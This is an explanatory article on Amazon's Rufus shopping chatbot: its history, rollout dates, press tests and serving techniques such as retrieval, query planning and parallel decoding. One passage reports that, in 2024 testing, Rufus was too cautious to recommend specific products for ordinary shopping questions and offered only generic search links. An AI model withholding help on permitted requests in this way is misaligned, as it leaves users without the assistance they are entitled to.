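# Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping chatbot, 2024 to 2026

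## What Rufus was and where it came from

Rufus was a chatbot in Amazon's online store. Customers typed or spoke questions in ordinary language, and it answered them, compared products and suggested things to buy, using Amazon's catalogue, customer reviews and material from the web. Amazon released it to a small group of US customers on 1 February 2024. Amazon counted more than 300 million customers who used Rufus in 2025, but that figure does not show how many used it repeatedly. From 13 May 2026, Amazon replaced it in the United States with Alexa for Shopping, which combined Rufus's functions and its use of each customer's shopping history with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

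### Shopping on Amazon before Rufus

Amazon's store has hundreds of millions of products in over 35 categories, including far more coffee makers than the five to ten a shop might stock, and Amazon acknowledges that choosing among them can take time. Customers have long found products mainly through the search bar. A basic keyword search system records which words appear on each product page, finds the pages that match the words in the query, and ranks them. Amazon also tailors what each customer sees, using signals such as price, reviews, delivery speed, return rates and the customer's own browsing and purchases.

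Sellers pay Amazon to show sponsored listings among the search results. M.G. Siegler, a technology commentator, complained that a generic search on Amazon increasingly brought up whatever was being advertised, and thought that a conversation about what the shopper wanted made more sense, if it worked well. His complaint is one user's impression, but it describes the kind of search Amazon built Rufus for, in which the customer has a need but no particular product in mind.

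Customers also had recommendations, reviews and answers from other people to help them. Amazon began recommending books by machine learning more than 25 years ago and later extended recommendations to the rest of the store. In 2022 alone, by Amazon's count, 125 million customers contributed nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings. Many product pages also had a section where shoppers posted questions and other people answered them. This was the closest thing to asking someone in a shop, but it only helped if somebody had already asked the same question about the same item or the customer was willing to wait for a reply.

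One of the example questions Amazon used to launch Rufus was "what do I need for cold-weather golf?", which keyword search handles poorly. The only useful keywords are "golf" and "cold-weather", and they match the wrong products. A thermal vest would keep a golfer warm, but its product page may never contain the word "golf", while a page selling golf balls contains it throughout and is no help against the cold. Keyword search also returns a ranked list of individual items, when the customer wants to know which kinds of things to buy, such as a golf base layer.

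*The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus*, a post on the company's research site, Amazon Science, lists questions that a customer might ask a helpful sales assistant in a physical shop, starting with one about golf. Rufus was supposed to reply as the assistant would, with categories such as golf base layers, jackets and gloves, which the customer could then browse. The difference between Rufus and search was not quite so clear, since Amazon was improving the search bar in the same years. By late 2025 it described a search system that tried to work out a customer's intent as well as matching keywords, though search still returned a list of items.

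### How a language model answers a shopping question

Rufus could handle such a question because it ran on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting one token after another. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. "Washable" might be one token in one model and two ("wash" and "able") in another. Given all the tokens so far, the LLM computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

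Suppose a customer looking at a jacket asks whether it is machine washable. The question doesn't contain the answer, so the LLM relies on its training text. That text covered many jackets, and most jackets are machine washable, so the LLM will probably answer with a fluent and confident "yes", even if this one needs dry cleaning.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives an LLM the information it needs to answer a question. If a shopper asks whether a garment can be machine washed, other software first fetches relevant documents, such as the washing instructions from the listing and perhaps a review by someone whose garment shrank, and gives their text to the LLM along with the question. With "dry clean only" in the text it predicts from, the LLM is likely to answer "no". Because prices, stock and reviews change all day, it is useful that Amazon can update the documents without retraining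 the LLM.

An article from Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, reposted by HKU SPACE, describes Rufus as a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system that fetched product information from Amazon's own search results for the customer's query. Rufus therefore still depended on the older search engine, and poor search results would give the LLM poor material. Retrieval can't guarantee reliable responses, although the article describes it as "making sure" that they are reliable. A listing may be wrong, reviewers may contradict each other, and an LLM can misstate a document it has been given. Amazon's launch announcement was more careful and warned customers that the technology would not always get things right.

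Amazon built its own LLM for Rufus and trained it on the catalogue, customer reviews, customers' questions and answers, and information from the web. By November 2025, Amazon was routing questions among several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Amazon's own Nova, and retrieving information from newspapers and magazines as well as from its store.

### Review highlights and Alexa

Two other Amazon products are easy to confuse with Rufus. The first is review highlights, the short AI-written summaries of customer reviews on product pages. Fortune (2023) reported their introduction on 14 August 2023, nearly six months before Rufus, after tests earlier that year. Digital Trends reproduced a test summary for an air purifier. According to the summary, many customers praised the machine for clearing the air, found it quiet and liked its looks, but opinions differed on whether it helped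 with allergies and asthma. It ended with a note that AI had generated the paragraph from the text of customer reviews.

A review highlight covered one product, used only that product's reviews, and appeared automatically. Customers could not use it to ask how loud an air purifier was at night, or whether a cheaper one would do. Rufus took questions and follow-up questions, and could discuss products from the whole catalogue. The two overlapped on product pages, where customers could tap the suggested question "What do customers say?" to get an overview of the reviews from Rufus. This may be why Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) described Rufus as a bot that summarized reviews and suggested purchases. Review highlights were also an early part of a larger plan. Search Engine Land had reported in May 2023 that Amazon intended to bring generative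 AI into its search.

Amazon announced Alexa in November 2014, long before Rufus, as a voice assistant that plays music, controls household devices and answers questions aloud, mostly through the company's Echo speakers. Customers could speak to Rufus too, but in 2024 it replied only with text and images, inside the shopping app or website, which made products easier to compare. Siegler argued that Alexa, as a voice-first product, was badly suited to shopping because people want to see what they are buying. He guessed that Rufus might supplant Alexa, but Amazon kept the Alexa name instead.

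In 2024 there was little outward sign that Rufus and Alexa would merge. King Africa RTV's *The weird way AI assistants get their names*, a repost of a magazine feature, quotes Rajiv Mehta, Amazon's vice president for search and conversational shopping. Asked about combining the two, Mehta declined to speculate and said the teams were "completely separate at this point".

### The name

Amazon named the chatbot after Rufus, a Welsh corgi who belonged to Susan and Eric Benson, two early employees. He came to work with them from 1996, when the company had fewer than 20 staff in a former janitorial supply warehouse. Amazon tells the story on its site. Before the Bensons joined, they asked Jeff Bezos, the founder, whether they could bring the dog, and Bezos asked whether he was a good dog. Staff used to hold Rufus over a keyboard and lower his paw onto it to launch new pages of the website. According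 to the magazine feature, they also used his paw to launch the system that recommended books based on what other customers had read, one of Amazon's first attempts at automated shopping advice.

The dog later appeared on Amazon's error pages and received presents from customers. He died in 2009. A building at the Seattle headquarters is named after him, and Mehta said the team developed the chatbot there and named it after the building. Amazon also tested the name in many of the countries where it operates and, according to Mehta, found that customers liked it.

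### Dates and countries

Amazon opened Rufus country by country, usually with a beta (a trial release) for some customers before it let in the rest.

- 1 February 2024: Amazon announced Rufus and started the US beta in its mobile app. The date comes from Amazon's own index of Mehta's articles.
- 12 July 2024: all US customers gained access in the app, as reported in PYMNTS's *Rufus, Amazon’s AI Shopping Companion, Rolls Out Nationwide*. Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, began four days later.
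- Late August 2024: a beta began in India, according to Alchempro's *Amazon introduces conversational shopping assistant Rufus in India* (2024).
- September 2024: Rufus reached the United Kingdom, and Amazon announced that all US customers could use it on desktop computers.
- Late 2024: betas followed in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, as reported in Engadget's *Amazon’s AI-powered shopping assistant Rufus launches in Europe today*. Canada's started on 29 October, by the account in Chain Store Age's *Amazon pilots 'Rufus' generative AI shopping assistant in Canada* (2024).
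- 18 November 2025: Amazon announced more than 50 technical upgrades, a date given by PPC Land (2025). Rufus could now remember facts about a customer and place some orders by itself.
- 13 May 2026: Alexa for Shopping began to replace Rufus in the United States, as Mehta told the reporters of Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026).
- 12 November 2026: Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping in Canada, Germany, Austria and Japan.

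Sources disagree about whether Rufus became available to everyone in the United States in July or September 2024, probably because Amazon revised its July article to add the desktop version and gave it a new date. Rufus became available to all US customers in the app in July. Customer Experience Dive reported the expansion at the time, with a statement from Mehta that it was still "early days" for Rufus, and Quartz reported it as a release in time for Prime Day. The same statement appears word for word in an article that Amazon lists under 18 September. That article now announces availability "in the Amazon Shopping app and on desktop", while the July reports mention only the app.

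Some of the trade press later reported the app expansion as new. Retail Technology's *Amazon expands AI assistant use* (2024), published on 24 September, described an expansion to all US customers on the app, which had happened ten weeks earlier. The desktop version was announced on 18 September, but Neowin's *Amazon launches Rufus AI shopping assistant for all US customres* noted that it had already been visible for a few weeks. The safest dates are July for the app and September for desktop. Amazon's launch pages for India and the United Kingdom need the same caution, since both now describe a later stage than the launch, with Rufus open to all customers in the app and on desktop.

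Rufus kept its beta label even after it became fully available, and was still in beta when it was replaced, according to Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*. In that article, the e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas called the change "a graduation party for Rufus". Amazon described it as a renaming, in a line it added to its article on the November 2025 upgrade. Both descriptions are partly right. The shopping functions continued under the new name, but Amazon also connected them to Alexa+, the version of Alexa that it had rebuilt on generative AI and announced in February 2025, so what a customer told an Alexa speaker could now affect what the store suggested.

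Coverage of the product abroad had the same ambiguity. *Alexa für Shopping* (Hesse, 2026) reported the launch in Germany and Austria of a free assistant that combined Rufus's existing functions with the knowledge and personalization of Alexa+. *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada* (Blake, 2026) reported that Canadians could use the assistant in the app and on Amazon.ca without a Prime membership or an Echo. *Amazon、AIショッピングアシスタント「Rufus」を「Alexa for Shopping」に刷新* (CoRRiENTE, 2026) reported that Rufus had been renamed in Japan and was now part of the Alexa service.

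## The 2024 launch and the first independent tests

In its announcement of 1 February 2024, Amazon listed five uses for Rufus, with example questions for each.

- Learning about a category: "what to consider when buying headphones?" Rufus would reply with general advice, before the customer had looked at any particular pair.
- Shopping for an occasion or purpose: "I want to start an indoor garden." Rufus would suggest kinds of product, such as seed starters, potting mix and grow lights, along with narrower questions that the customer could tap.
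- Comparing categories: "what's the difference between lip gloss and lip oil?" The comparison was between types of product, not between two brands.
- Getting recommendations: "best dinosaur toys for a 5-year-old." Amazon promised results that fitted the question.
- Asking about one product: "is this pickleball paddle good for beginners?" The customer asked this on the paddle's own page, so Rufus didn't have to work out which paddle.

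Later in 2024, Amazon said customers were also asking Rufus when their dog treats would arrive, when they had last ordered sunscreen, and what they needed to make a soufflé. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Brings Rufus AI Shopping Assistant to All US Customers* (2024) reported that Rufus would also write celebrity biographies and suggest lakes to visit in Maine. People who tested Rufus in 2024 mostly asked it about shopping.

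### Answering from the listing, reviews and customer questions

To answer a question about one product, Rufus drew on the listing details, customer reviews, and community Q&As, where shoppers had answered each other. Suppose a customer asks whether a cordless drill is easy to hold, another of Amazon's examples. The listing may give the weight and mention a rubber grip, but a manufacturer is unlikely to write that its own drill is awkward. A reviewer may have found it heavy when working overhead, and an owner may have explained in the Q&As that a smaller battery helps. From this text, the LLM can write that the drill weighs 1.5 kilograms, that most reviewers like the grip, and that some get tired holding it above their heads. The customer could have found the same information on the page, but only by reading through the reviews.

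In Aftermath's hostile 2024 review, *Please Tell Me Amazon's AI Sucks On Purpose*, editor Riley MacLeod looked at what Rufus offered on the pages of books. For a story collection that MacLeod had edited, Rufus suggested asking whether the book was about trans people, and answered that it was, citing the product description. For the novel *Summer Fun*, Rufus suggested asking whether the book was easy to read, then answered that the listing did not mention reading difficulty and that the reviews did not discuss the style.

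MacLeod concluded that Rufus could tell customers only what they could already see, which seems fair for these books. But Rufus did admit that the page didn't contain the information, which is better than guessing. It is stranger that Amazon's own software had suggested the question when its sources didn't contain the answer.

Those sources could also be wrong. Hadero (2024), in the Associated Press report *E-commerce sites want AI bots to make holiday shopping easier*, pointed out that the reviews Rufus uses would include fake ones that people post to raise or lower a product's sales. Nicole Greene, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner, told Hadero it was unclear how Amazon weighted reviews against other material.

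Sellers complained that Rufus got their products wrong. A coffee seller, whose post appears in ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's AI shopping assistant Rufus is often wrong*, said Rufus had listed bitterness as a positive attribute of the coffee, although reviewers had hardly ever complained of it. In *RUFUS giving false compatibility data to customers*, a vehicle parts seller, Seller_RF2CRYtDtfXRo, wrote that customers had returned parts after Rufus wrongly told them what would fit. Both accounts are one-sided and come from sellers with money at stake, but a wrong answer about fit is a serious mistake for a shopping assistant.

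### How customers opened the chat

In the beta, customers typed or spoke questions for Rufus into the usual search bar, where the prompt now read "search or ask a question". If Amazon's software treated the query as one for Rufus, a chat box appeared at the bottom of the screen. Customers could expand it to read the answer, tap a suggested question or ask a follow-up, and could swipe it down to return to the ordinary search results.

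Axios' *Prompt*, a hands-on test published on 5 March 2024, found it good that customers could use Rufus without having heard of it, but bad that they could not easily choose whether to summon it and could not turn it off once they had access. GeekWire, which tested the beta in the same period, was able to open the chat deliberately by pulling up a tab at the bottom of the app. But customers who typed a question into the search bar could not be sure whether Rufus or the search engine would respond.

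This confused the testers as well. Axios asked for gift ideas for people with extreme political views. Rufus refused to suggest gifts for a Nazi sympathizer, saying it could not recommend gifts that promoted harmful ideologies. Two other requests returned ordinary search results, which Axios later updated its story to make clear. The results for a Christian nationalist included T-shirts supporting the cause, while those for a white supremacist included T-shirts that mostly opposed white supremacy. Any limits Amazon had set for Rufus did not apply to questions that went to the search engine.

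When Amazon made Rufus available to all US customers on 12 July 2024, shoppers opened the chat by tapping an icon, Bloomberg Law reported that day. Axios had described the search-bar version on 5 March, so Amazon changed the design between those dates. The icon, a pair of chat bubbles with a sparkle, was in the navigation bar at the bottom of the app, and later at the top left of the desktop site.

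The icon gave customers the choice that Axios had found missing. They could tap it to use Rufus or type in the search bar to get a list of products. But they had to notice the icon and think of using it, and someone who had typed into Amazon's search bar for twenty years had little reason to look elsewhere. Amazon brought AI answers back to the search bar in May 2026, when it replaced Rufus.

Desktop users had less choice. MacLeod complained that a panel of suggested questions appeared unprompted on the left of the screen and would not go away. Some developers published tools to remove it. Talion (2025), in *Amazon Rufus Remover*, put the panel's width at about 330 pixels, and the description of a Firefox add-on, *Rufus Remover*, included a complaint about chat panels that opened unprompted. The tools had only 213 installs and 329 users, very few for a store of Amazon's size, so most people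 either put up with the panel or never looked for a way to remove it.

### Tests during the beta

The journalists who tried Rufus in early 2024 each asked their own questions and judged the answers informally. None scored answers to a fixed set of questions, so their results are more like product reviews than measurements.

Axios's reporter asked Rufus for gifts for several people, including an imaginary journalist who was obsessed with Lego and liked sports, and others who matched the descriptions of a cousin and an 11-year-old son. The suggestions were rather generic. The reporter acknowledged that this was a hard test, since it is difficult to beat a shopper's knowledge of their own family, and thought Rufus might do better with gifts for people the shopper barely knew.

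When the reporter asked what to keep in mind when buying a washing machine, Rufus covered capacity, load type, noise and energy efficiency. The same question about an ice maker returned only a series of ice makers to buy. Buying advice of this kind was the first use Amazon listed for Rufus. The ice makers may have come from ordinary search, given how the beta divided up questions, but a customer would still have received no advice.

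GeekWire, which had asked Amazon for access, got the best single result of these early tests. Its reporter wanted a trainer, a stand that turns a road bike into an exercise bike, but didn't know the bike's wheel size. Given only the make and model, a Raleigh Cadent 2, Rufus replied that the bike had 700c wheels and quick-release axles, recommended the kind of trainer that presses against the wheel, and suggested several compatible ones. The reporter confirmed the wheel size on Google. A keyword search would have been difficult without knowing the wheel size.

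Later in the same chat, the reporter asked whether a different group of trainers would fit. Rufus replied that it did not have enough information about the bike, and it gave the same reply after the reporter repeated the make and model. GeekWire attributed this to "AI amnesia", but losing track of the conversation can't be the whole explanation, since the reporter had just supplied the missing detail again. Perhaps the software found the bike's specifications the first time but not the second. Yao also found Rufus capable but inconsistent in *Testing Amazon Rufus with a Web Agent*, an undated test that used simulated conversations about a hat. Yao's company makes tools for testing AI agents, so it has an interest in finding such faults.

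Rufus handled GeekWire's other questions fairly well. It gave plenty of relevant detail about stick vacuum cleaners and a useful answer on whether a particular cat food was suitable for kittens. Asked when the next order would arrive, it explained where to look and linked to the orders page, but did not give a date.

Shira Ovide of The Washington Post tested Rufus over several days in March 2024 and wrote that it "wasn't a disaster" but was "mostly useless". Rufus made poor recommendations for cycling gloves, and it recommended no products when she asked for help with composting at home, although Amazon had advertised it for a similar request, starting an indoor garden. ConsumerAffairs later summarized her results.

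### From search links to named products

Marketplace Pulse, an e-commerce research firm founded by Juozas Kaziukėnas, tested Rufus about a month after the July release and divided its questions into two groups. Contextual questions asked about a product the shopper had already selected, such as whether a pair of gloves would work with a smartphone. Broad questions asked for help finding a product, such as the best cycling gloves for winter.

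Rufus handled the contextual questions well, but it occasionally made up answers and could not say what the selected item cost or whether it had been cheaper on Prime Day. It did badly on broad questions. Asked for the best winter cycling gloves, it returned a few links to product searches that the shopper could have typed without help, and it would not recommend particular gloves. It also could not say which batteries for a TV remote were the cheapest. Marketplace Pulse thought Amazon had made Rufus too cautious to be useful.

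By November 2024 Amazon had changed Rufus to answer such questions with five specific products, and a shopper could buy one by tapping the product and then the buy button. The earlier version had sometimes recommended products more readily than Marketplace Pulse described. Months before, it had suggested several suitable bike trainers to GeekWire, but the links mostly led to search results for the product's name instead of to its page.

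Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's Shopping AI Is Confident and Wrong* describes errors the firm found when it tried the new version. Rufus recommended items that were not televisions when asked for gaming televisions, and items that were not the cheapest when asked for the cheapest options. It also suggested marathon shoes that, in Kaziukėnas's view, no runner or coach would choose, and a list of winter gloves that looked random to him. So the change had made some answers worse. A link to a search is not much help, but it isn't false and it leaves the shopper to compare the products, while a shopper who trusts a short list of five may never see the better options.

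The complaints about televisions and prices are the strongest evidence, because anyone can check whether an item is a television or whether a cheaper one exists. The judgments about shoes and gloves depend on the tester's taste. Marketplace Pulse did not publish how many questions it asked or how often Rufus failed, so the test shows that these errors happened but not how common they were. ConsumerAffairs and Hadero repeated the results within weeks, but their articles do not independently confirm the television error.

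Hadero, however, did report a new test, which also found problems with prices. An Associated Press reporter asked which of several sellers had the lowest price on a football jersey, and Rufus could not answer. When asked to compare prices for a popular skin serum, it gave the price before the current discount.

### Why questions about one product went better

A question about one product is easier to answer because the hard part of the search is already done. If a customer on a product page asks whether the gloves work with a smartphone, the page identifies the gloves and contains all the relevant text, often including an explicit answer.

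Answering "What are the best cycling gloves for winter?" takes far more work. Amazon's catalogue had more than 40,000 cycling gloves, according to Marketplace Pulse. The software had to choose candidates, find out how warm and waterproof each pair was, and rank them, and a mistake at any step would spoil the answer. Reviews and product descriptions were also less helpful, because most reviewers write only about the pair they bought and almost every seller of winter gloves describes them as warm. The best pair also depends on the customer, who may ride for twenty minutes in light rain or for four hours in snow.

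Some of the errors look like poor retrieval. In *How to Save on Shopping with Artificial Intelligence*, a reviewer for AARP, the American organization for older people, asked Rufus for coffee grinders that were easy to clean, and the results included a container of cleaning tablets. The tablets' page probably mentions both cleaning and coffee grinders, so it matches the words of the request, much as golf balls match a search for cold-weather golf clothes. An accessory whose listing mentions gaming TVs could appear among the televisions for the same reason, though this is a guess because Marketplace Pulse did not name the items.

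Finding the cheapest item is a different problem because it requires the current price of every suitable product. Ordinary software can easily sort those prices from low to high. An LLM that has been given a handful of product pages can at best find the cheapest of those, and it can get even that wrong if one of the prices is out of date, as with the serum.

Another possible reason for the gap is that errors about a single product are harder to notice. A tester can see at a glance that something isn't a television, but checking whether a drill is comfortable or a part fits a particular car usually means buying it. The vehicle-parts seller learned of the wrong answers from customers who had already ordered. A drone specialist at Digital Camera World spotted that Rufus had illustrated its answer about the Ryze Tello with a picture of a different drone, an error most shoppers would have missed.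 The difference between the two kinds of question was probably real, since it has a plain technical explanation and Marketplace Pulse saw it clearly, but these tests may exaggerate it.

### Amazon's replies and later tests

Amazon's response to the criticism in late 2024 largely repeated its warning at the launch. A spokesperson told ConsumerAffairs that generative AI was still in its early days, that the company cared about accuracy and would keep training its models, and that customers could press the thumbs-down button on a bad answer. Amazon did not dispute the specific errors or say which it had fixed.

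In December, Amazon's Rajiv Mehta told Hadero that the company had programmed Rufus to ask clarifying or follow-up questions, and that its recommendations had become more helpful as a result. This is a sensible remedy for vague requests because only the shopper has the missing information. The Associated Press reporter's conversation shows how much difference more detail could make. When asked for gifts for a brother, Rufus first suggested a T-shirt, a keychain with charms, and a multifunctional knife engraved "BEST BROTHER EVER". After five minutes of chat, it was suggesting Barcelona football jerseys. A jersey is a better present for a brother who would want one, but five minutes is a long time to spend getting that suggestion.

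Amazon changed Rufus a great deal after the 2024 tests. Reviews from 2025 were more favorable, but the reviewers did not repeat the earlier questions, so their results can't show whether Amazon had corrected particular mistakes.

AARP's reviewer, writing in the May/June 2025 Bulletin, had asked Rufus dozens of questions and found it helpful in deciding what to buy. Rufus gave excellent suggestions when asked for cheaper alternatives to expensive products, the kind of open recommendation it had handled badly the previous autumn. It also explained the important differences between two brands of fountain pen ink and summarized reviews very well. The only outright error the review described was the one about the cleaning tablets.

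The reviewer also compared Rufus with general chatbots and liked Perplexity best. When asked for cheaper alternatives to an Apple iPad cover, Rufus gave specific models with prices and links, while Google's Gemini only listed products. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave fuller information about quality, and Rufus would not show deals from other retailers.

In November 2025, Bloomberg's reporters asked several shopping chatbots what to buy their mother for Christmas. A gift request is a lenient test of accuracy because almost no answer is wrong, but it does show whether a chatbot tries to find out who the gift is for. The most common suggestion was a bathrobe (Soper and Day, 2025, *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas*). Walmart's Sparky picked a pink one with "Mama Bear" on it, ChatGPT suggested one from Victoria's Secret, and Perplexity offered a wooden photo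 frame. Only Rufus asked questions before answering. It asked about the mother's interests and hobbies and the shopper's budget, and when told she loved classic films, it suggested a DVD set of Spencer Tracy and Katharine Hepburn movies.

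## Prime Day 2024: how an answer was made and delivered

Prime Day 2024 began on 16 July, four days after Amazon opened Rufus to every US customer in its app. Amazon (2024) announced afterwards that Rufus had helped "millions of customers" during the 48-hour sale. Customers were used to almost instant search results, but an LLM's replies are slower and more expensive to produce. Amazon's engineers later published posts explaining how they made Rufus fast enough. The posts also promote the chips and cloud services that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells to other companies, and their speed and cost figures are Amazon's own measurements.

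### From question to answer

Suppose a customer asks "what are the differences between trail shoes and running shoes?", one of Amazon's example questions. Before Rufus could write an answer, a separate model called the query planner had to identify what the customer wanted and what information to fetch. AWS's *How Rufus doubled their inference speed and handled Prime Day traffic* describes the query planner's job as classifying the query and improving retrieval.

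In July 2024, Amazon scientists published *REAPER* (Joshi, Sarwar and colleagues, 2024), which describes a planner like this. They tested it on a conversational shopping assistant that they did not name, so Rufus may have used a different planner. Given the question "What time will my sheet pan arrive tomorrow?", the planner's first step was to turn "tomorrow" into a range of dates, and its second was to look for a shipment in that range that matched "sheet pan". A request for nut-free chocolate coins needed only a product search. A small change in wording could change which steps were needed. An LLM may be able to answer from its training how much memory "a Galaxy phone" has, but if the customer writes "my Galaxy phone", the software must first find out which one they bought.

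An LLM can also plan as it goes, by fetching something, reading it and choosing what to fetch next. With a large model, the extra rounds of reasoning can add several seconds. Joshi and colleagues instead trained a fairly small model, Mistral 7B, to write the whole plan at once. It chose the right sequence of tools 95% of the time and gave them the right search terms and other inputs 92% of the time. Before training, it had invented unnecessary steps, such as a final comparison when a customer asked about the tread on a tire.

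The remaining planning errors matter because everything else depends on the plan. Such an error might explain why Rufus found a bike's specifications for GeekWire's reporter once but could not find them again.

Once the plan was complete, other software fetched the material. For the shoe question, this could include catalogue entries for both kinds of shoe, reviews by people who had run in them, and answers from the community Q&As. Rufus could also call the store's internal services, according to Amazon Science. The best source depended on the question. Reviews, for example, are good evidence of whether a shoe grips in mud but not of when a parcel will arrive.

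The main LLM then began generating an answer from the question and the retrieved text. In AWS's sample conversation, Rufus answered that the two kinds of shoe differ in tread and the ground they suit. Its suggestions included a Saucony trail running shoe and a Salomon hiking shoe, although the customer had not asked about hiking.

A full answer could take several seconds, so Rufus streamed each token to the customer's screen as soon as the LLM produced it. Customers could start reading in less than a second, according to AWS's *Scaling Rufus, the Amazon generative AI-powered conversational shopping assistant*.

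Amazon trained the LLM to produce markup along with the words of its answer, giving short instructions for how to display each part. While the answer was still arriving, other software queried Amazon's internal systems and filled in the data, a process Amazon calls hydration. A product card, the small panel with a picture and a link, can therefore show the current price from the store's database, which is much safer than having an LLM predict the price token by token.

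Hydration can't correct a bad choice of product or a mistake in the text around the card. When Rufus gave the Associated Press an outdated price for a skin serum, either the price did not come from a live lookup or the lookup returned the wrong price.

### A model trained for shopping

Amazon trained the Rufus LLM mainly on shopping data from the start, whereas developers usually train an LLM on general text and then adapt it to a particular subject. Amazon's scientists controlled how much each source of data contributed.

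Amazon had first considered existing models, its engineers recall in AWS's *How Rufus scales conversational shopping experiences to millions of Amazon customers*. Most did badly on Amazon's tests of shopping questions, and others were larger, and so slower and more expensive to run. A model that only had to be good at shopping could be smaller. But each new round of training took weeks or months, which is one reason Amazon later added other companies' models.

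Customers could rate an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Amazon used the ratings for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favor the kind of output that earns a reward. Amazon Science describes customers as potentially the best source of this feedback, which is true for questions where they can judge the answer right away, such as a request for gift ideas. But a shopper who reads that a part fits their car may press thumbs up days before the part arrives and turns out not to fit, so ratings given on the spot can reward confident mistakes. Amazon did not say how many customers rated their answers or how much the ratings improved them.

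### Suggested questions

Customers often didn't have to think of a question, because Rufus suggested several they could tap. *Bridging the Gap Between Information Seeking and Product Search Systems*, a 2024 paper that mentions Rufus as an early example, proposes suggesting questions so that shoppers don't have to switch between a store and a web search engine. It also discusses the harder problem of how to check the quality of those questions.

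In *Question Suggestion for Conversational Shopping Assistants Using Product Metadata*, Amazon researchers Vedula, Rokhlenko and Malmasi (2024) tested a method for writing suggested questions. They gave an LLM a review or part of a product description and asked it for a question that the passage answered. The question also had to be relevant, useful and fluent, and to sound like something a customer would ask. The questions for each product had to differ from one another.

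One passage was an angry review of a toilet paper holder that attached to the wall with glue instead of screws. From this, the LLM produced the question "Will removing the toilet paper holder leave behind sticky residue or cause wall damage?" This is an excellent question that the manufacturer is unlikely to raise. The suggested question for a smart doorbell was much duller: "What are key features of this doorbell?"

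The researchers tried the method on 1,000 passages and had another LLM, GPT-4, grade the results. They compared Claude 2, with and without examples in its instructions, against a smaller model they had trained on 1,800 pairs of passages and questions. GPT-4 judged that the passage answered the question in 63% to 72% of cases, depending on the version. In more than half of the remaining cases, it judged that the passage answered part of the question. People who checked 75 examples agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time about answerability but only 61% about usefulness, so the usefulness scores are less reliable.

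This was an offline pilot, and the questions Rufus showed may have come from a different method. Still, the pilot makes it easier to understand why Rufus suggested a question about the novel *Summer Fun* that it could not answer. Vedula and colleagues designed their method to avoid such questions, but over a quarter still got through.

Amazon can write suggestions in advance, so customers don't have to wait for them. Paul Roberts, a director of technology at AWS, said in a December 2025 talk that Amazon did this for some of Rufus's questions, according to Kazuya's automatic transcript, *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Writing suggestions in advance is also cheaper. *Substrate-Portable Execution for Production LLM Workflows* (2026), by Kulkarni, Gopinath and other engineers who work on Rufus, describes preparing content for frequent requests in large batches, for which the published price is half that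 of live processing.

### Parallel decoding and the planner's time limit

On Prime Day the planner had to finish within 300 milliseconds. Streaming could not hide a delay in planning, because Rufus needed the complete plan before it could write the first word of an answer. If that word was to appear within a second and the planner took its full 300 milliseconds, Rufus had 700 milliseconds to retrieve documents, read them and start writing.

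The planner was itself a language model that normally produced one token at a time. Each token requires a forward pass, a full run through the model, for which the chip has to read all the model's weights (the numbers set in training) from memory. Reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chip could check several tokens in the same pass for little extra time if it were given guesses for them.

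Amazon's solution was parallel decoding. AWS's description of it closely matches Medusa, a published method that the post recommends to AWS customers. An ordinary LLM has one output layer, or head, which predicts the next token. *Medusa* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds several small heads that guess the tokens after that. The first guesses the token two places ahead, the second guesses the token three places ahead, and so on.

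Each head produces more than one guess, and software arranges the guesses in a tree. If one head produces two tokens and the next produces three, there are six possible continuations. The model then processes the whole tree in a single pass, with each token using only the tokens before it on its own branch. This shows what the model itself would have generated at each point. The software keeps the longest branch that matches the model's own output and discards the others.

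Suppose the planner has one extra head and has to write "compare trail shoes with running shoes", where each word is one token. Given the customer's question, its ordinary head predicts "compare". The extra head predicts two candidates for the word after "compare": "trail" and "running".

| Pass | Continuations checked | Plan after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "compare trail", "compare running" | compare trail |
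| 2 | "shoes with", "shoes and" | compare trail shoes with |
| 3 | "running shoes", "running socks" | compare trail shoes with running shoes |

In the first pass, the model's own prediction for the word after "compare" is "trail", so the software keeps both words. The pass also produces the next prediction, "shoes", and two guesses for the word after it. Six tokens take three passes instead of the six that ordinary decoding would need. At 80 milliseconds a pass, the plan would take 240 milliseconds instead of 480 and would meet the limit.

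When every guess is wrong, the pass still yields one token. Wrong guesses therefore waste time but don't change the answer, as long as the software accepts only tokens the model would have written anyway. Cai and colleagues also describe a looser rule that accepts any sufficiently likely token, and AWS did not say which rule Rufus used.

The planner had four extra heads and a tree four levels deep, which Amazon trimmed using sample data. AWS reported that this doubled the speed of text generation and halved its cost. The speedup is plausible, since Cai and colleagues measured gains of 2.2 to 2.8 times on other models. The lower cost may simply follow from the speedup, because a chip that finishes each plan in half the time can serve twice as many customers for the same money. AWS compared the new speed with ordinary decoding in one place and with "traditional processors" in another. If the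 second comparison is right, part of the gain came from the chips.

AWS summarized this as "two times faster response times", which overstates the improvement if it refers to the customer's whole wait. If, for example, the planner's time fell from 600 milliseconds to 300 and everything else before the first word took 700, the wait would fall from 1.3 seconds to 1 second, or by about a quarter.

### How one machine served many customers

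AWS's version of parallel decoding handled one request at a time. That suited a planner with a strict time limit but would have been wasteful for long answers. Once a chip has read the model's weights from memory, it can use them for several customers at once, so Amazon grouped requests into batches when generating answers.

Answers vary greatly in length, and nobody can reliably predict how long one will be. Suppose a machine can write two answers at a time and three customers send questions. Ana's answer needs 20 tokens, Ben's 200 and Carla's 30.

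With static batching, the machine starts Ana's and Ben's answers together and takes no new requests until both are finished. Ana's answer is finished after 20 steps, but her place stays empty for another 180 while the machine finishes Ben's. Carla's answer then starts, and it ends at step 230. With continuous batching, the software checks for a free place after every token, so Carla takes Ana's place after step 20 and her answer is finished by step 50. Ben's answer is finished at step 200 either way.

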